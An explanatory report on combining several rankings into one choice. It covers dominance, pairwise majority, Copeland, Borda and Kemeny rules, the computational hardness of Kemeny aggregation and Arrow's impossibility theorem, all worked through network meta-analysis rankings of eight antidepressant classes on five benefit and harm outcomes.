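# Ranking alternatives from several criteria: aggregation rules, impossibility theorems and the choice of one best treatment

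## What does it mean to rank alternatives on several criteria?

Ranking alternatives on several criteria means combining several orderings of the same options into one ordering or one choice. Doctors face this problem whenever treatments differ in both benefit and harm. For example, the antidepressant that relieves symptoms in the most patients may also be one that many patients stop taking because of its side effects. A doctor treating depression has to choose one drug even when trials rank the drugs differently for benefit and for harm.

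Choosing an antidepressant remains a major challenge in everyday practice, and many people stop treatment early because of side effects or because they notice no benefit, according to the University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026). The tool, PETRUSHKA, is software that doctor and patient use together during a consultation. *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* (Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues, 2025) describes how it predicts, for the individual patient, how severe the symptoms will be after eight weeks on each drug (efficacy), how likely the patient is to stop taking it (acceptability), and how likely various side effects are. It then ranks the drugs using these predictions and the patient's own view of which side effects would be most bothersome. The designers gave efficacy, acceptability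 and side effects a weight of one third each.

In a trial with more than 500 adults in Brazil, Canada and the UK, patients whose doctors used the tool were around 40% less likely to stop their antidepressant within eight weeks than patients under usual care. This is good evidence for the tool as a package but not for its equal one-third weights, because the trial did not compare them with any others. Different weights could put a different drug at the top of the list.

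A guideline panel has the same problem on behalf of many patients. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely applicable procedure. The panel begins with evidence on what patients value and the smallest difference in each outcome that they would consider important. It then makes a strong recommendation for one treatment over another if the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, and a conditional recommendation if the balance is less clear. Each judgement compares only two treatments. Eight treatments make 28 pairs, and 28 separate judgements may not form a single consistent ranking.

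### Alternatives, criteria and profiles

An *alternative* is one of the options to be ranked, such as a treatment. A *criterion* is a way in which one alternative can be better than another. In medicine, it is usually an outcome, such as response to treatment or adverse events.

A *ranking* orders the alternatives from best to worst, possibly with ties. It must be complete, meaning that for any two alternatives, either one ranks above the other or they tie. It must also be transitive, meaning that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. Mathematicians call such an ordering a weak order.

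A *profile* is a list of rankings, one for each criterion. An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns every admissible profile, meaning every profile that could turn up, into one overall ranking or choice. A panel that picks a favourite after seeing the data has a rule only if it can also say what it would have chosen had the data been different. This is a demanding requirement, because eight alternatives allow 40,320 rankings without ties, and five criteria therefore allow about 10²³ profiles.

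One alternative *dominates* another when it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The other alternative is then *dominated*. Dominance is the natural place to start with any profile because it requires no judgement about which criteria matter more, but it tends to leave many pairs of alternatives unranked.

### From voters to criteria

The theory began with elections. In 1781 Jean-Charles de Borda proposed adding up the positions that each candidate holds in the voters' rankings. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proposed comparing the candidates two at a time by majority, and he found that the majority preferences can form a *cycle*. If three voters rank three candidates ABC, BCA and CAB, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever candidate is chosen, a majority prefers another.

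Borda, Condorcet and most of their successors studied the properties of particular voting procedures. Kenneth Arrow, then a graduate student, reversed this approach in work he published in 1951. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), he started from properties one might want in a procedure, asked which procedures have them, and proved that none has them all. Arrow allowed his procedures to use only rankings because he saw no sense in adding one person's strength of preference to another's without a common unit.

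Arrow and Raynaud (1986) later took up criteria in *Social Choice and Multicriterion Decision-Making*, which addresses the industrial management problem of ordering a large number of alternatives when the criteria conflict or have no common measure. People had proposed many methods, including majority comparison, but Arrow and Raynaud thought these depended too much on their proposers' judgement and biases. They preferred to state explicit conditions first and derive the method from them, as Arrow had done for voting.

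*Social Choice Theory and Multicriteria Decision Aiding*, by Bouyssou, Marchant and Perny, credits Arrow and Raynaud with the observation that one can move between the two fields by exchanging "alternative" for "candidate" and "criterion" for "voter". The formal definitions above do not change. The paper also warns against pushing the translation too far. For instance, democratic elections count each voter equally, whereas a decision-maker may have good reason to treat one criterion as more important than another.

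### Eight antidepressant classes and five outcomes

The example used throughout is the drug treatment of depressive disorders in primary care. *Efficacy and Acceptability of Pharmacological Treatments for Depressive Disorders in Primary Care* (Linde, Kriston and colleagues, 2015) combines 66 randomised trials with 15,161 patients and groups the drugs into classes. *Identifying compromise solutions across multiple treatment benefit—harm profiles in multivariate network meta-analysis* (Evrenoglou, Chaimani and colleagues, 2026) re-analyses 59 of these studies to illustrate a new statistical method. Both papers use network meta-analysis, which combines trials to compare many treatments at once, including pairs that no trial has tested against each other.

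Several class names refer to "reuptake inhibitors", drugs that slow the removal of signalling chemicals such as serotonin and noradrenaline from the gaps between nerve cells. The last column gives the number of treatment groups ("arms") in the trials that Linde and colleagues analysed.

| Class | What it is | Arms |
|---|---|---|
| Hypericum | Extracts of St John's wort, a herbal remedy | 14 |
| Low-dose SARI | Trazodone, a serotonin antagonist and reuptake inhibitor, at less than the standard dose | 5 |
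| SNRI | Venlafaxine, a serotonin–noradrenaline reuptake inhibitor | 6 |
| TCA | Tricyclic and tetracyclic antidepressants, such as amitriptyline | 37 |
| SSRI | Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors, such as paroxetine and fluoxetine | 37 |
| rMAO-A | Moclobemide and minaprine, which reversibly block an enzyme that breaks signalling chemicals down | 6 |
| NaSSa | Mianserin and mirtazapine, noradrenergic and specific serotonergic antidepressants | 10 |
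| Placebo | A dummy treatment | 24 |

The data also contain a ninth class, noradrenaline reuptake inhibitors (NRI), with only one arm, which tested reboxetine. The example leaves this class out because it has no value for adverse events in the standard version of the analysis.

Two of the five outcomes, early response and early remission, measure benefit. Early response means a patient's score on a depression scale falls by at least half, and early remission means the score drops below a fixed threshold. The other three outcomes measure harm or acceptability: how many patients had adverse events, how many left the study for any reason (loss to follow-up), and how many left because of adverse events.

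For each outcome, Evrenoglou and colleagues gave every class a SUCRA value, a performance score between 0 and 1. Higher is always better, so a high score on adverse events means few of them. Sorting the scores from their standard model gives the five rankings that make up the profile.

| Place | Early response | Early remission | Adverse events | Loss to follow-up | Loss to follow-up due to adverse events |
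|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hypericum (0.84) | Low-dose SARI (0.80) | Low-dose SARI (0.81) | Low-dose SARI (0.92) | Hypericum (0.84) |
| 2 | Low-dose SARI (0.80) | SNRI (0.79) | Hypericum (0.75) | Hypericum (0.87) | Placebo (0.83) |
| 3 | SNRI (0.75) | Hypericum (0.73) | Placebo (0.66) | rMAO-A (0.54) | rMAO-A (0.80) |
| 4 | TCA (0.62) | TCA (0.57) | NaSSa (0.65) | SNRI (0.51) | Low-dose SARI (0.77) |
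| 5 | SSRI (0.55) | SSRI (0.47) | rMAO-A (0.54) | SSRI (0.48) | SSRI (0.48) |
| 6 | rMAO-A (0.31) | NaSSa (0.35) | SSRI (0.31) | Placebo (0.43) | TCA (0.32) |
| 7 | NaSSa (0.20) | rMAO-A (0.27) | SNRI (0.26) | TCA (0.41) | SNRI (0.26) |
| 8 | Placebo (0.05) | Placebo (0.01) | TCA (0.03) | NaSSa (0.30) | NaSSa (0.19) |

The SNRI class shows the conflict between benefit and harm. It ranks third and second on the two benefit outcomes but seventh on adverse events. Placebo shows the opposite pattern, ranking last on both benefit outcomes but second on loss to follow-up due to adverse events, as expected of a pill with no active ingredient. It ranks only sixth on loss to follow-up for any reason, probably because patients also stop taking a treatment that doesn't help them.

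The table contains both ranks and scores, but only the scores preserve the size of the gaps between treatments. On loss to follow-up, Hypericum is 0.05 behind low-dose SARI and rMAO-A is 0.33 behind Hypericum, yet each gap is one place in the ranking. Sorting the scores gives the ranking, but the scores cannot be recovered from it.

A large difference in scores can correspond to a small difference in what patients care about, such as their chance of responding to treatment. On early response, Hypericum scores 0.84 and the SSRIs 0.55. Linde and colleagues estimate that the odds of response are 2.03 times those on placebo for Hypericum and 1.69 times for the SSRIs. They calculate that if 40% of patients respond to placebo, 53% would respond to an SSRI. For Hypericum, the figure would be 57.5% (own calculation). Hypericum, ranked first, would therefore help four or five more patients in a hundred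 than an SSRI, ranked fifth, and the difference between the two classes was not statistically significant.

### What dominance settles in the example

The following comparisons were calculated for this report from the published scores. Hypericum is ahead of TCA, SSRI, rMAO-A, NaSSa and placebo on all five outcomes. Low-dose SARI is ahead of SNRI, TCA, SSRI and NaSSa on all five. Each of the other six alternatives is therefore dominated by at least one of these two. Neither dominates all six, because the SNRI class is ahead of Hypericum on early remission, and both rMAO-A and placebo are ahead of low-dose SARI on loss to follow-up due to adverse events.

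Any rule that never puts a dominated alternative first must therefore choose Hypericum or low-dose SARI, but dominance can't decide between them. Hypericum is ahead on early response and on loss to follow-up due to adverse events. Low-dose SARI is ahead on the other three outcomes, which are early remission, adverse events and loss to follow-up for any reason.

The five outcomes are not independent, so low-dose SARI's lead of three outcomes to two is a weaker reason to prefer it than it may seem. Every patient who leaves a study because of adverse events is also counted among those who leave for any reason, and most patients in remission will also have responded. Evrenoglou and colleagues estimate a correlation of 0.55 between treatment effects on the two loss-to-follow-up outcomes, and of 0.59 between those on response and remission. The count would have been different if the trialists had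 recorded one measure of dropout instead of two.

Even the reduction from eight alternatives to two depends on two differences of 0.01. Placebo is dominated only because Hypericum beats it by 0.84 to 0.83 on loss to follow-up due to adverse events, and SNRI only because low-dose SARI beats it by 0.80 to 0.79 on early remission. If either difference were reversed, the losing alternative would rank first on that outcome, so nothing could dominate it.

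Dominance is defined exactly, but the scores it compares are estimates, so other analyses of the same trials can change which alternatives are dominated. Evrenoglou and colleagues also fitted a model that lets similar outcomes inform one another. In that model's scores, to two decimals, low-dose SARI ties with Hypericum on three outcomes and beats it on the other two, so it dominates Hypericum. Placebo has the top score for loss to follow-up due to adverse events, so it is no longer dominated. In their separate analyses of each outcome, which use a closely related score, only TCA, SSRI and NaSSa are dominated, leaving five alternatives in contention. (These counts are also this report's own calculations, again without NRI.)

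None of this is clinical advice. Evrenoglou and colleagues use the data only to illustrate and compare methods, and Linde and colleagues judged most of the 66 trials to be of mediocre or weak quality, with 32 at high risk of bias. The strong results for low-dose SARI come from five arms, and no trial in the collection compared it directly with placebo. Hypericum carries a high risk of harmful interactions with other drugs, and trials typically exclude patients with several illnesses, who are likely to be taking drugs that interact with it.

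For a patient who cannot safely take Hypericum, the list of alternatives excludes it from the start. Low-dose SARI still dominates SNRI, TCA, SSRI and NaSSa, but nothing now dominates rMAO-A or placebo, so the choice is among those two and low-dose SARI.

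## How do Borda, Kemeny and other rules combine rankings?

Dominance narrows the antidepressant example to Hypericum and low-dose SARI but does not rank one above the other. Choosing between them requires a rule that lets a lead on one criterion make up for a deficit on another. The best-known rules that use only rankings are pairwise majority, Copeland's rule, Borda's rule and Kemeny's rule. All four can work from a single table showing how many criteria rank each alternative above each other one.

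### The table of pairwise counts

Let n(x, y) be the number of criteria that rank x above y. Of the five outcomes, SNRI ranks above SSRI on early response, early remission and loss to follow-up for any reason, and below it on the other two. So n(SNRI, SSRI) = 3 and n(SSRI, SNRI) = 2. When no criterion has ties, the two counts for a pair add up to the number of criteria.

Each cell in the table below shows the number of outcomes in the example on which the class in the row ranks above the class in the column. We calculated these counts, and every result for the example in the rest of this section, from the scores that Evrenoglou and colleagues published.

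| | SARI | Hypericum | rMAO-A | SNRI | SSRI | Placebo | TCA | NaSSa | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-dose SARI | – | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 31 |
| Hypericum | 2 | – | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 31 |
| rMAO-A | 1 | 0 | – | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 16 |
| SNRI | 0 | 1 | 2 | – | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 17 |
| SSRI | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | – | 3 | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| Placebo | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | 3 | 3 | 13 |
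| TCA | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | – | 4 | 11 |
| NaSSa | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | – | 7 |

Of the 28 pairs, nine are unanimous, seven split 4 to 1 and twelve split 3 to 2. In those twelve pairs, a change of order on one outcome would reverse the majority. The table does not show which outcomes make up each count, so a rule that uses only this table treats a lead on early response the same as a lead on adverse events.

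### Pairwise majority and Copeland's rule

Pairwise majority puts x above y when n(x, y) is larger than n(y, x). The difference between the two counts is the *margin*:

m(x, y) = n(x, y) − n(y, x)

SNRI beats TCA by 4 to 1, a margin of 3, while rMAO-A beats SNRI by 3 to 2, a margin of 1.

Majority results can form a cycle, in which case they don't give a ranking, but the 28 results in this example have no cycle. Every number above the diagonal of the table is 3 or more, so each class beats all the classes listed after it. The majority ranking is low-dose SARI, Hypericum, rMAO-A, SNRI, SSRI, placebo, TCA, NaSSa. Low-dose SARI is the Condorcet winner because it beats all seven others.

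Copeland's rule, which dates from 1951, turns the majority results into a score by counting wins:

C(x) = the number of alternatives y for which m(x, y) > 0

In the example, the scores run from 7 for low-dose SARI down to 0 for NaSSa, so Copeland's rule reproduces the majority ranking. The rule also gives a result when there is a cycle, though often with ties. In Condorcet's three-candidate cycle, each candidate wins one comparison and loses one, so all three tie.

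Some of the majority results look odd, such as the rMAO-A class coming third although it ranks sixth and seventh on the two benefit outcomes, and placebo coming ahead of two classes of antidepressants. This is mainly because three of the five outcomes measure harm or acceptability and only two measure benefit, so the first three decide a comparison whenever they agree. They decide six of the twelve pairs that split 3 to 2, including rMAO-A against SNRI and placebo against both TCA and NaSSa. With two benefit outcomes and only one harm outcome, the benefit outcomes would decide these six pairs instead.

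### Borda's rule

On each criterion, Borda's rule gives an alternative one point for every alternative ranked below it. With eight alternatives, first place earns seven points, second place six, and last place none. Hypericum ranks first, third, second, second and first on the five outcomes, so its Borda count is 7 + 5 + 6 + 6 + 7 = 31.

The same number appears at the end of Hypericum's row in the table, because a Borda count is a row sum:

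B(x) = Σ n(x, y), summed over all alternatives y other than x

Alternative x receives one point each time it beats another alternative y on a criterion. Borda's procedure adds these points criterion by criterion and the row sum adds them opponent by opponent, so both give the same total.

The Borda counts are 31 for Hypericum, 31 for low-dose SARI, 17 for SNRI, 16 for rMAO-A, 14 for SSRI, 13 for placebo, 11 for TCA and 7 for NaSSa. Sorting by these counts gives the same order as sorting by average place. Hypericum and low-dose SARI share the best average, 1.8, and SNRI comes next at 4.6.

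Borda therefore differs from pairwise majority in two ways. It ties the two leading treatments, whereas majority puts low-dose SARI first, and it ranks SNRI above rMAO-A, whereas majority ranks rMAO-A above SNRI. The next table shows why. A positive number means the class named first in the column heading is ahead by that many places.

| Outcome | Hypericum against low-dose SARI | SNRI against rMAO-A |
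|---|---|---|
| Early response | +1 | +3 |
| Early remission | −2 | +5 |
| Adverse events | −1 | −2 |
| Loss to follow-up | −1 | −1 |
| Loss to follow-up due to adverse events | +3 | −4 |
| Sum (difference in Borda count) | 0 | +1 |

Majority uses only the signs in each column. Both columns have two pluses and three minuses, so Hypericum and SNRI both lose. Borda adds the numbers, so Hypericum's three-place lead on loss to follow-up due to adverse events makes up for most of its deficits elsewhere, and SNRI's large leads on the benefit outcomes slightly outweigh its deficits on the other three.

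The number of places between two treatments is a poor measure of how much better one is than the other. On loss to follow-up due to adverse events, hypericum scores 0.84 and low-dose SARI 0.77, and hypericum leads by three places because placebo and rMAO-A fall between them. On early remission, low-dose SARI leads hypericum by the same 0.07 (0.80 to 0.73), but by only two places because only SNRI falls between them. A Borda comparison of two treatments therefore depends on which other treatments are in the list.

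The tie for first place is also fragile, because it depends on the same two differences of 0.01 as the dominance result. If SNRI ranked above low-dose SARI on early remission, low-dose SARI would drop to 30 points and Hypericum would win outright. If placebo ranked above Hypericum on loss to follow-up due to adverse events, low-dose SARI would be the sole winner. Neither change would affect the majority ranking, because low-dose SARI now beats SNRI, and Hypericum beats placebo, on all five criteria, and each would still win 4 to 1.

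A standard way to compare Borda's rule with others is to check whether each ranks the Condorcet winner first. *Ordinal ranking methods for multicriterion decision making*, a 1996 article in Naval Research Logistics, does this for Borda's method and four others for ranking on several criteria. Copeland's rule always ranks the Condorcet winner first, since an alternative that beats every other has the highest possible number of wins. Borda's rule does not always do so, and neither does any other rule that assigns fixed points to places and sorts by the total, as Dwork, Kumar and colleagues (2001) note in *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web*.

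### Kemeny's rule

John Kemeny's rule, proposed in 1959, selects the ranking of all the alternatives that disagrees with the criteria least often. It counts disagreements with the *Kendall tau distance*, the number of pairs of alternatives that two rankings put in opposite orders. This distance is also the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring alternatives that turns one ranking into the other.

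For eight alternatives, the distance runs from 0, for identical rankings, to 28, for a ranking and its reverse. The rankings for early response and early remission are 3 apart. The rankings for early response and adverse events are 15 apart, so they disagree on more than half of the 28 pairs.

The Kemeny score of a ranking r is the sum of its distances to the criteria's rankings. It can also be read off the pairwise table:

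K(r) = Σ n(y, x), summed over all pairs in which r puts x above y

A Kemeny ranking is one with the lowest possible score. The example has 28 pairs and five outcomes, so scoring a ranking involves 140 comparisons.

However a ranking orders a pair, it adds at least the smaller of the pair's two counts to the total disagreement. Nine pairs have a smaller count of 0, seven have 1 and twelve have 2, so the total for any ranking is at least 7 + 24 = 31. The majority ranking achieves 31 because it orders every pair as the majority does, so it is the Kemeny ranking. The same reasoning works for any profile with a strict majority on every pair and no cycle. In that case, as Clémençon and Irurozki (2026) recall in *Beyond Kemeny Medians*, the Kemeny ranking is unique and equals the Copeland ranking.

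In the example, the Kemeny ranking is also identical to the ranking for loss to follow-up for any reason. Its distances to the five outcome rankings, in the order of the table above, are 7, 8, 8, 0 and 8.

Low-dose SARI leads Hypericum by the smallest possible margin. Swapping the two raises the score from 31 to 32, whereas the best ranking with any other class first scores 39. Borda's ranking scores almost as well, with 32 if low-dose SARI is first and 33 if Hypericum is first.

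If the criteria have different weights, n(x, y) becomes the total weight of the criteria that rank x above y, and the formulas for Borda and Kemeny stay the same. But the weights affect the two rules differently. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (Lederer, Peters and Wąs, 2024) gives the example of a traveller who wants to sort hotels with weights of 60% on price, 30% on reviews and 10% on location. Kemeny's rule returns the ranking by price alone, because price has more than half the total weight. Borda's rule can rank a slightly more expensive hotel higher if its reviews are much better.

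Three related rules use other summaries of the same rankings:

- Ranking by median rank sorts the alternatives by the middle one of their places, which in the example puts low-dose SARI first, Hypericum second and SNRI third, with rMAO-A and SSRI tied behind them.
- Squared Kemeny minimises the sum of the squared distances to the criteria's rankings, which makes it behave more like an average, where Kemeny's rule behaves like a median.
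- Egalitarian Kemeny minimises the largest distance to any one criterion's ranking.

### What Kemeny's rule does with a cycle

When the majorities form a cycle, no ranking can agree with all of them, and Kemeny's rule has to overrule at least one. Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, states the cost as an identity:

K(r) = (the sum of the smaller counts over all pairs) + (the sum of the margins that r overrules)

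The first part is the same for every ranking, so only the second part affects the choice. Each majority comparison can be drawn as an arrow from the winner to the loser, weighted by the margin. A Kemeny ranking then corresponds to removing every cycle by reversing arrows with the least possible total weight.

The antidepressant data contain such a case. Evrenoglou and colleagues also analysed each outcome separately, which gave slightly different rankings from their standard model. In the rankings from the separate analyses, NaSSa beats rMAO-A by 3 to 2, rMAO-A beats TCA by 3 to 2, and TCA beats NaSSa by 4 to 1. Replacing TCA with either SNRI or SSRI gives the same kind of cycle.

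All three cycles contain the arrow from NaSSa to rMAO-A, which has a margin of 1, so reversing it removes all three. Keeping it would mean reversing other arrows with a total margin of at least 3. Kemeny's rule therefore reverses NaSSa's win over rMAO-A and gives the ranking Hypericum, low-dose SARI, rMAO-A, SNRI, SSRI, TCA, NaSSa, placebo, with 35 disagreements.

The winner also changes. In the separate analyses, Hypericum ranks above low-dose SARI on early remission, so it beats low-dose SARI 3 to 2 instead of losing 2 to 3. Borda also puts Hypericum first here, by 30 points to 28. For these data, the choice of statistical model affects first place at least as much as the choice between Borda and Kemeny.

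### Why Kemeny rankings can be hard to compute

Borda's rule needs only addition, and Copeland's rule needs one comparison per pair of alternatives. Kemeny's rule is defined by a search over all possible rankings. A computer can check the 40,320 rankings of eight alternatives in a moment, but twenty alternatives have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings.

Some methods are faster than checking every ranking, but no known method is fast for every large profile. The problem is *NP-hard*, which means that a quick method for solving it would yield a quick method for every problem in NP. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check. "Quick" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. For example, "Is there a ranking with at most 31 disagreements?" is in NP because anyone given a ranking can quickly count its disagreements. Most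 experts believe that no quick method exists for any NP-hard problem, but nobody has proved this.

Researchers usually prove that a problem is NP-hard by *reduction*, translating every case of a problem already known to be hard into a case of the new one. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick did this for Kemeny's rule in 1989, but their proof allowed the number of rankings to grow. It left open whether the problem stays hard with only a few rankings, as there usually are when the rankings come from criteria.

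Dwork and colleagues proved in 2001 that finding a Kemeny ranking is hard for four input rankings and for every larger even number. They started from the problem of removing as few arrows as possible from a network so that no cycle remains. They added a point in the middle of each arrow, then wrote four rankings whose majorities reproduce the arrows of the enlarged network and tie every other pair of points 2 to 2. The problem is easy for two rankings, since either one is already a Kemeny ranking. Dwork and colleagues left the case of three open.

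Hardness is more difficult to prove for an odd number of rankings because no two alternatives can tie. Every pair therefore has an arrow in one direction or the other, and a proof cannot leave pairs unconnected. In 2019 Bachmeier and colleagues proved hardness for seven rankings, and therefore for every larger odd number, which left only three and five open.

*Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) settled both in July 2026 with a reduction found by an AI model. Peters had been asking language models for a proof for five rankings for some time, with little success. GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, a version of OpenAI's model that can use many copies of itself, found one after working alone for about six and three-quarter hours. It then found a proof for three rankings in about four hours, using the first proof and some notes by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Peters simplified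 the argument, wrote the paper and checked the reduction in the proof-checking language Lean with the help of Claude models. Madarasi independently proved the same result.

The reduction starts from the *maximum cut* problem, which is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. For each point, Peters builds six blocks of alternatives that can be ordered with the fewest disagreements in exactly two ways, one for each group. Each link adds two more alternatives, which cause fewer disagreements when the ends of the link are in different groups. The Kemeny ranking therefore gives the best division of the network.

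Adding a ranking together with its exact reverse changes no margin, so the best rankings stay the same. The hardness result for three rankings therefore extends to five, and finding a Kemeny ranking from five outcomes, the number in the antidepressant example, is NP-hard in general.

NP-hardness has no practical consequence for eight treatments, because it describes how the work can grow as the number of alternatives increases without limit. The profiles used to prove it are enormous. In Peters's construction, a network of ten points needs more than 14 million alternatives in each block.

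Strong agreement between the criteria also makes the problem easy. Madarasi uses the known fact that majorities cannot form a cycle if more than two-thirds of the rankings support each one. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three results in a cycle of three, so the average support in such a cycle cannot exceed two-thirds. With five outcomes, every pair would have to split at least 4 to 1 to meet this condition. In the example, twelve pairs split 3 to 2, so the absence of a cycle had to be checked directly.

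### Exact methods

When there is a cycle, the first step is often to split the alternatives into groups that can be ranked separately. If every alternative in one group beats every alternative in another by majority, every Kemeny ranking puts the whole first group above the second. In the separate analyses of the antidepressant data, Hypericum, low-dose SARI and placebo each form a group of one, so only the other five classes still have to be ordered. This reduces the number of orders to check from 40,320 to 120.

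*Dynamic programming* avoids checking every order even within a group. The best order for the alternatives in the top places depends only on which alternatives they are, not on the order of those below. The method therefore finds the best order for every possible set, starting with the smallest sets and reusing their solutions for larger ones. Eight alternatives have 256 sets, and twenty have about a million, which are far easier to check than 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders.

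*Integer programming* can handle many more alternatives. It gives each pair a variable that is 1 or 0, depending on which alternative comes first, and adds a constraint to rule out each cycle of three alternatives. For eight alternatives, this takes 28 variables and 112 constraints. General-purpose software then searches for the order with the least total disagreement with the rankings, discarding groups of orders once it can show that none of them is the best.

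Phung and Hamel (2026), in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules*, speed up the search for Kemeny rankings by settling the order of as many pairs as possible in advance. If the margin of x over y is large enough compared with the effect of any alternatives that could come between them, x must be above y in every Kemeny ranking. They tested the method on 2,400 artificial profiles, each with 5 to 20 rankings of 100 alternatives. Running on a laptop, it solved all but four within 300 seconds. The rankings in those four were almost random, agreeing with the underlying order of a pair only about 50.5% of the time.

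Real data gave similar results. Phung and Hamel ran the method on all the complete rankings without ties in PrefLib, a public library of preference data, and only four profiles exceeded the time limit. Each contained a group of more than 200 alternatives that majority comparisons could not split. Medical comparisons rarely include anywhere near that many treatments.

Even an exact method may not produce a single best ranking, because several rankings can share the lowest score. Phung and Hamel describe a profile of eight alternatives and four rankings in which several orders tie at 35 disagreements. A Kemeny rule that must return one ranking therefore needs a way to break ties.

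### Approximate methods

For very large problems, a ranking with close to the minimum number of disagreements may be good enough. Researchers describe methods for finding such rankings by their worst case. A method with a guarantee of 2, for instance, never produces a ranking with more than twice the minimum number of disagreements.

| Method | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Borda's rule | 5 |
| Copeland's rule | 4 |
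| Smallest total difference in places (footrule) | 2 |
| Combinatorial algorithm of van Zuylen and Williamson | 8/5 |
| Randomised algorithm of Ailon and colleagues | 11/7, on average |
| Algorithm based on linear programming | 4/3 |

*Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (Phung and Hamel, 2026) gives the guarantees for Copeland and the footrule, and a guarantee of 5 for a rule equivalent to Borda's when the rankings are complete. *Efficient Dynamic Rank Aggregation* (2025) also gives 5 for a method close to Borda's. The last three guarantees come from *Learning to Predict Combinatorial Structures* (2009), which also reports that Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy found a family of algorithms in 2007 that can get as close to the minimum as the user wishes, although more precision takes more time.

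The footrule shows how such a guarantee works. The *footrule distance* between two rankings adds up, over all alternatives, the number of places by which their positions differ. It is never smaller than the Kendall tau distance and never more than twice as large. Suppose that f is the ranking with the smallest total footrule distance to the criteria and k is a Kemeny ranking. Then

disagreements of f ≤ footrule total of f ≤ footrule total of k ≤ 2 × disagreements of k

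The ranking f is quick to find because the penalty for putting an alternative in a certain place does not depend on where the others go. Finding f is therefore a standard assignment problem, like matching workers to jobs at the lowest cost.

Results are usually much better than the worst case. In the main version of the example, Borda's ranking has at most 33 disagreements, about 6% more than the minimum of 31, although its guarantee would allow 155. But the guarantee doesn't cover which treatment comes first. Putting Hypericum first adds only one disagreement to the minimum, so a ranking can be very close to the minimum and still recommend a different treatment.

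Dwork and colleagues propose *local Kemenization*, a way to improve any starting ranking. It takes the alternatives in their starting order and adds them one at a time to the bottom of a new list. Each added alternative moves up past the one above it for as long as a majority ranks it higher. When the procedure starts from Borda's ranking with Hypericum first, low-dose SARI moves above Hypericum and rMAO-A moves above SNRI, which gives the Kemeny ranking. The procedure always reaches the Kemeny ranking when every pair has a strict majority and there is no cycle. If there are cycles, it may stop at a ranking that no swap of adjacent alternatives can improve but that is not the best overall.

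### When a treatment is missing from a criterion

The rules described so far assume that every criterion ranks every alternative. That assumption failed when Dwork and colleagues merged the top 100 results of seven search engines for 38 queries, because about two-thirds of the pages appeared in only one engine's list. Borda's merged rankings disagreed with the engines on 22% of comparisons on average, compared with 10.5% for a method that extends Copeland's rule. These results are weak evidence of how the two rules perform on complete rankings, but they show that missing entries are a particular problem for Borda, because its user must choose how many points to give an alternative on a criterion that does not rank it.

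NRI, the class left out of the example, raises the same problem on adverse events. Pairwise majority can compare it with the others on the remaining four outcomes. It loses to Hypericum, low-dose SARI, SNRI, TCA and SSRI, and ties 2 to 2 with rMAO-A, NaSSa and placebo.

NRI gets seven Borda points on those four outcomes. The fifth, adverse events, could add from zero to eight more, depending on where NRI would have ranked. NRI would come last if it gained none and would tie with TCA and placebo if it gained all eight.

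## Why can no rule have every reasonable property?

Suppose three treatments rank ABC on symptom relief, BCA on tolerability and CAB on long-term safety. By pairwise majority, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which is Condorcet's cycle with criteria in place of voters.

A cycle also makes step-by-step comparison unreliable, because a panel ends up recommending whichever treatment it left out of the first comparison. If it compares A with B first, it keeps A, then drops it for C. If it starts with B and C, it ends up with A, and if it starts with A and C, it ends up with B.

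Borda's rule gives A, B and C three points each, and the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB are equally good under Kemeny's rule. Both rules give a result despite the cycle, but Arrow's theorem shows that every rule that uses only rankings must fail some reasonable condition.

### Arrow's five conditions

The theorem concerns rules for a fixed list of alternatives and a fixed, finite list of criteria. It uses five conditions, given here in the form found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy but with criteria in place of people:

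- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives a result for every possible profile, including profiles with ties.
- *Overall ordering*: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking of the alternatives, possibly with ties.
- *Weak Pareto*: if every criterion ranks x strictly above y, the overall ranking puts x strictly above y.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if each criterion orders x and y the same way in one profile as in another, the overall ranking orders x and y the same way in both.
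- *No dictatorial criterion*: there is no single criterion such that, in every profile and for every pair, the overall ranking puts x strictly above y whenever that criterion does.

Arrow proved that if there are at least three alternatives and at least two criteria, no aggregation rule meets all five conditions.

Unrestricted domain requires the rule to handle every possible profile. Three alternatives have 13 possible rankings when ties are allowed, so three criteria give 13³ = 2,197 profiles. Weak Pareto requires very little, because it applies to a pair only when every criterion ranks the same alternative higher, with no ties. This happens for nine of the 28 pairs in the antidepressant example.

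A criterion is dictatorial if no combination of the other criteria can ever outweigh it. When it ties two alternatives, the rule can still use the other criteria to rank them.

Independence is the least obvious of the five. Endriss and Grandi (2016), in *Graph Aggregation*, describe it as the ability to decide on the ranking pair by pair. In both the profile ABC, BCA, CAB and the profile BAC, CAB, BCA, the first criterion ranks A above C and the other two rank C above A, so a rule that satisfies independence must order A and C the same way in each. Pairwise majority does this, putting C above A both times. Borda's rule violates independence because it ties A and C in the first profile but gives C three points and A two in the second, where B has moved.

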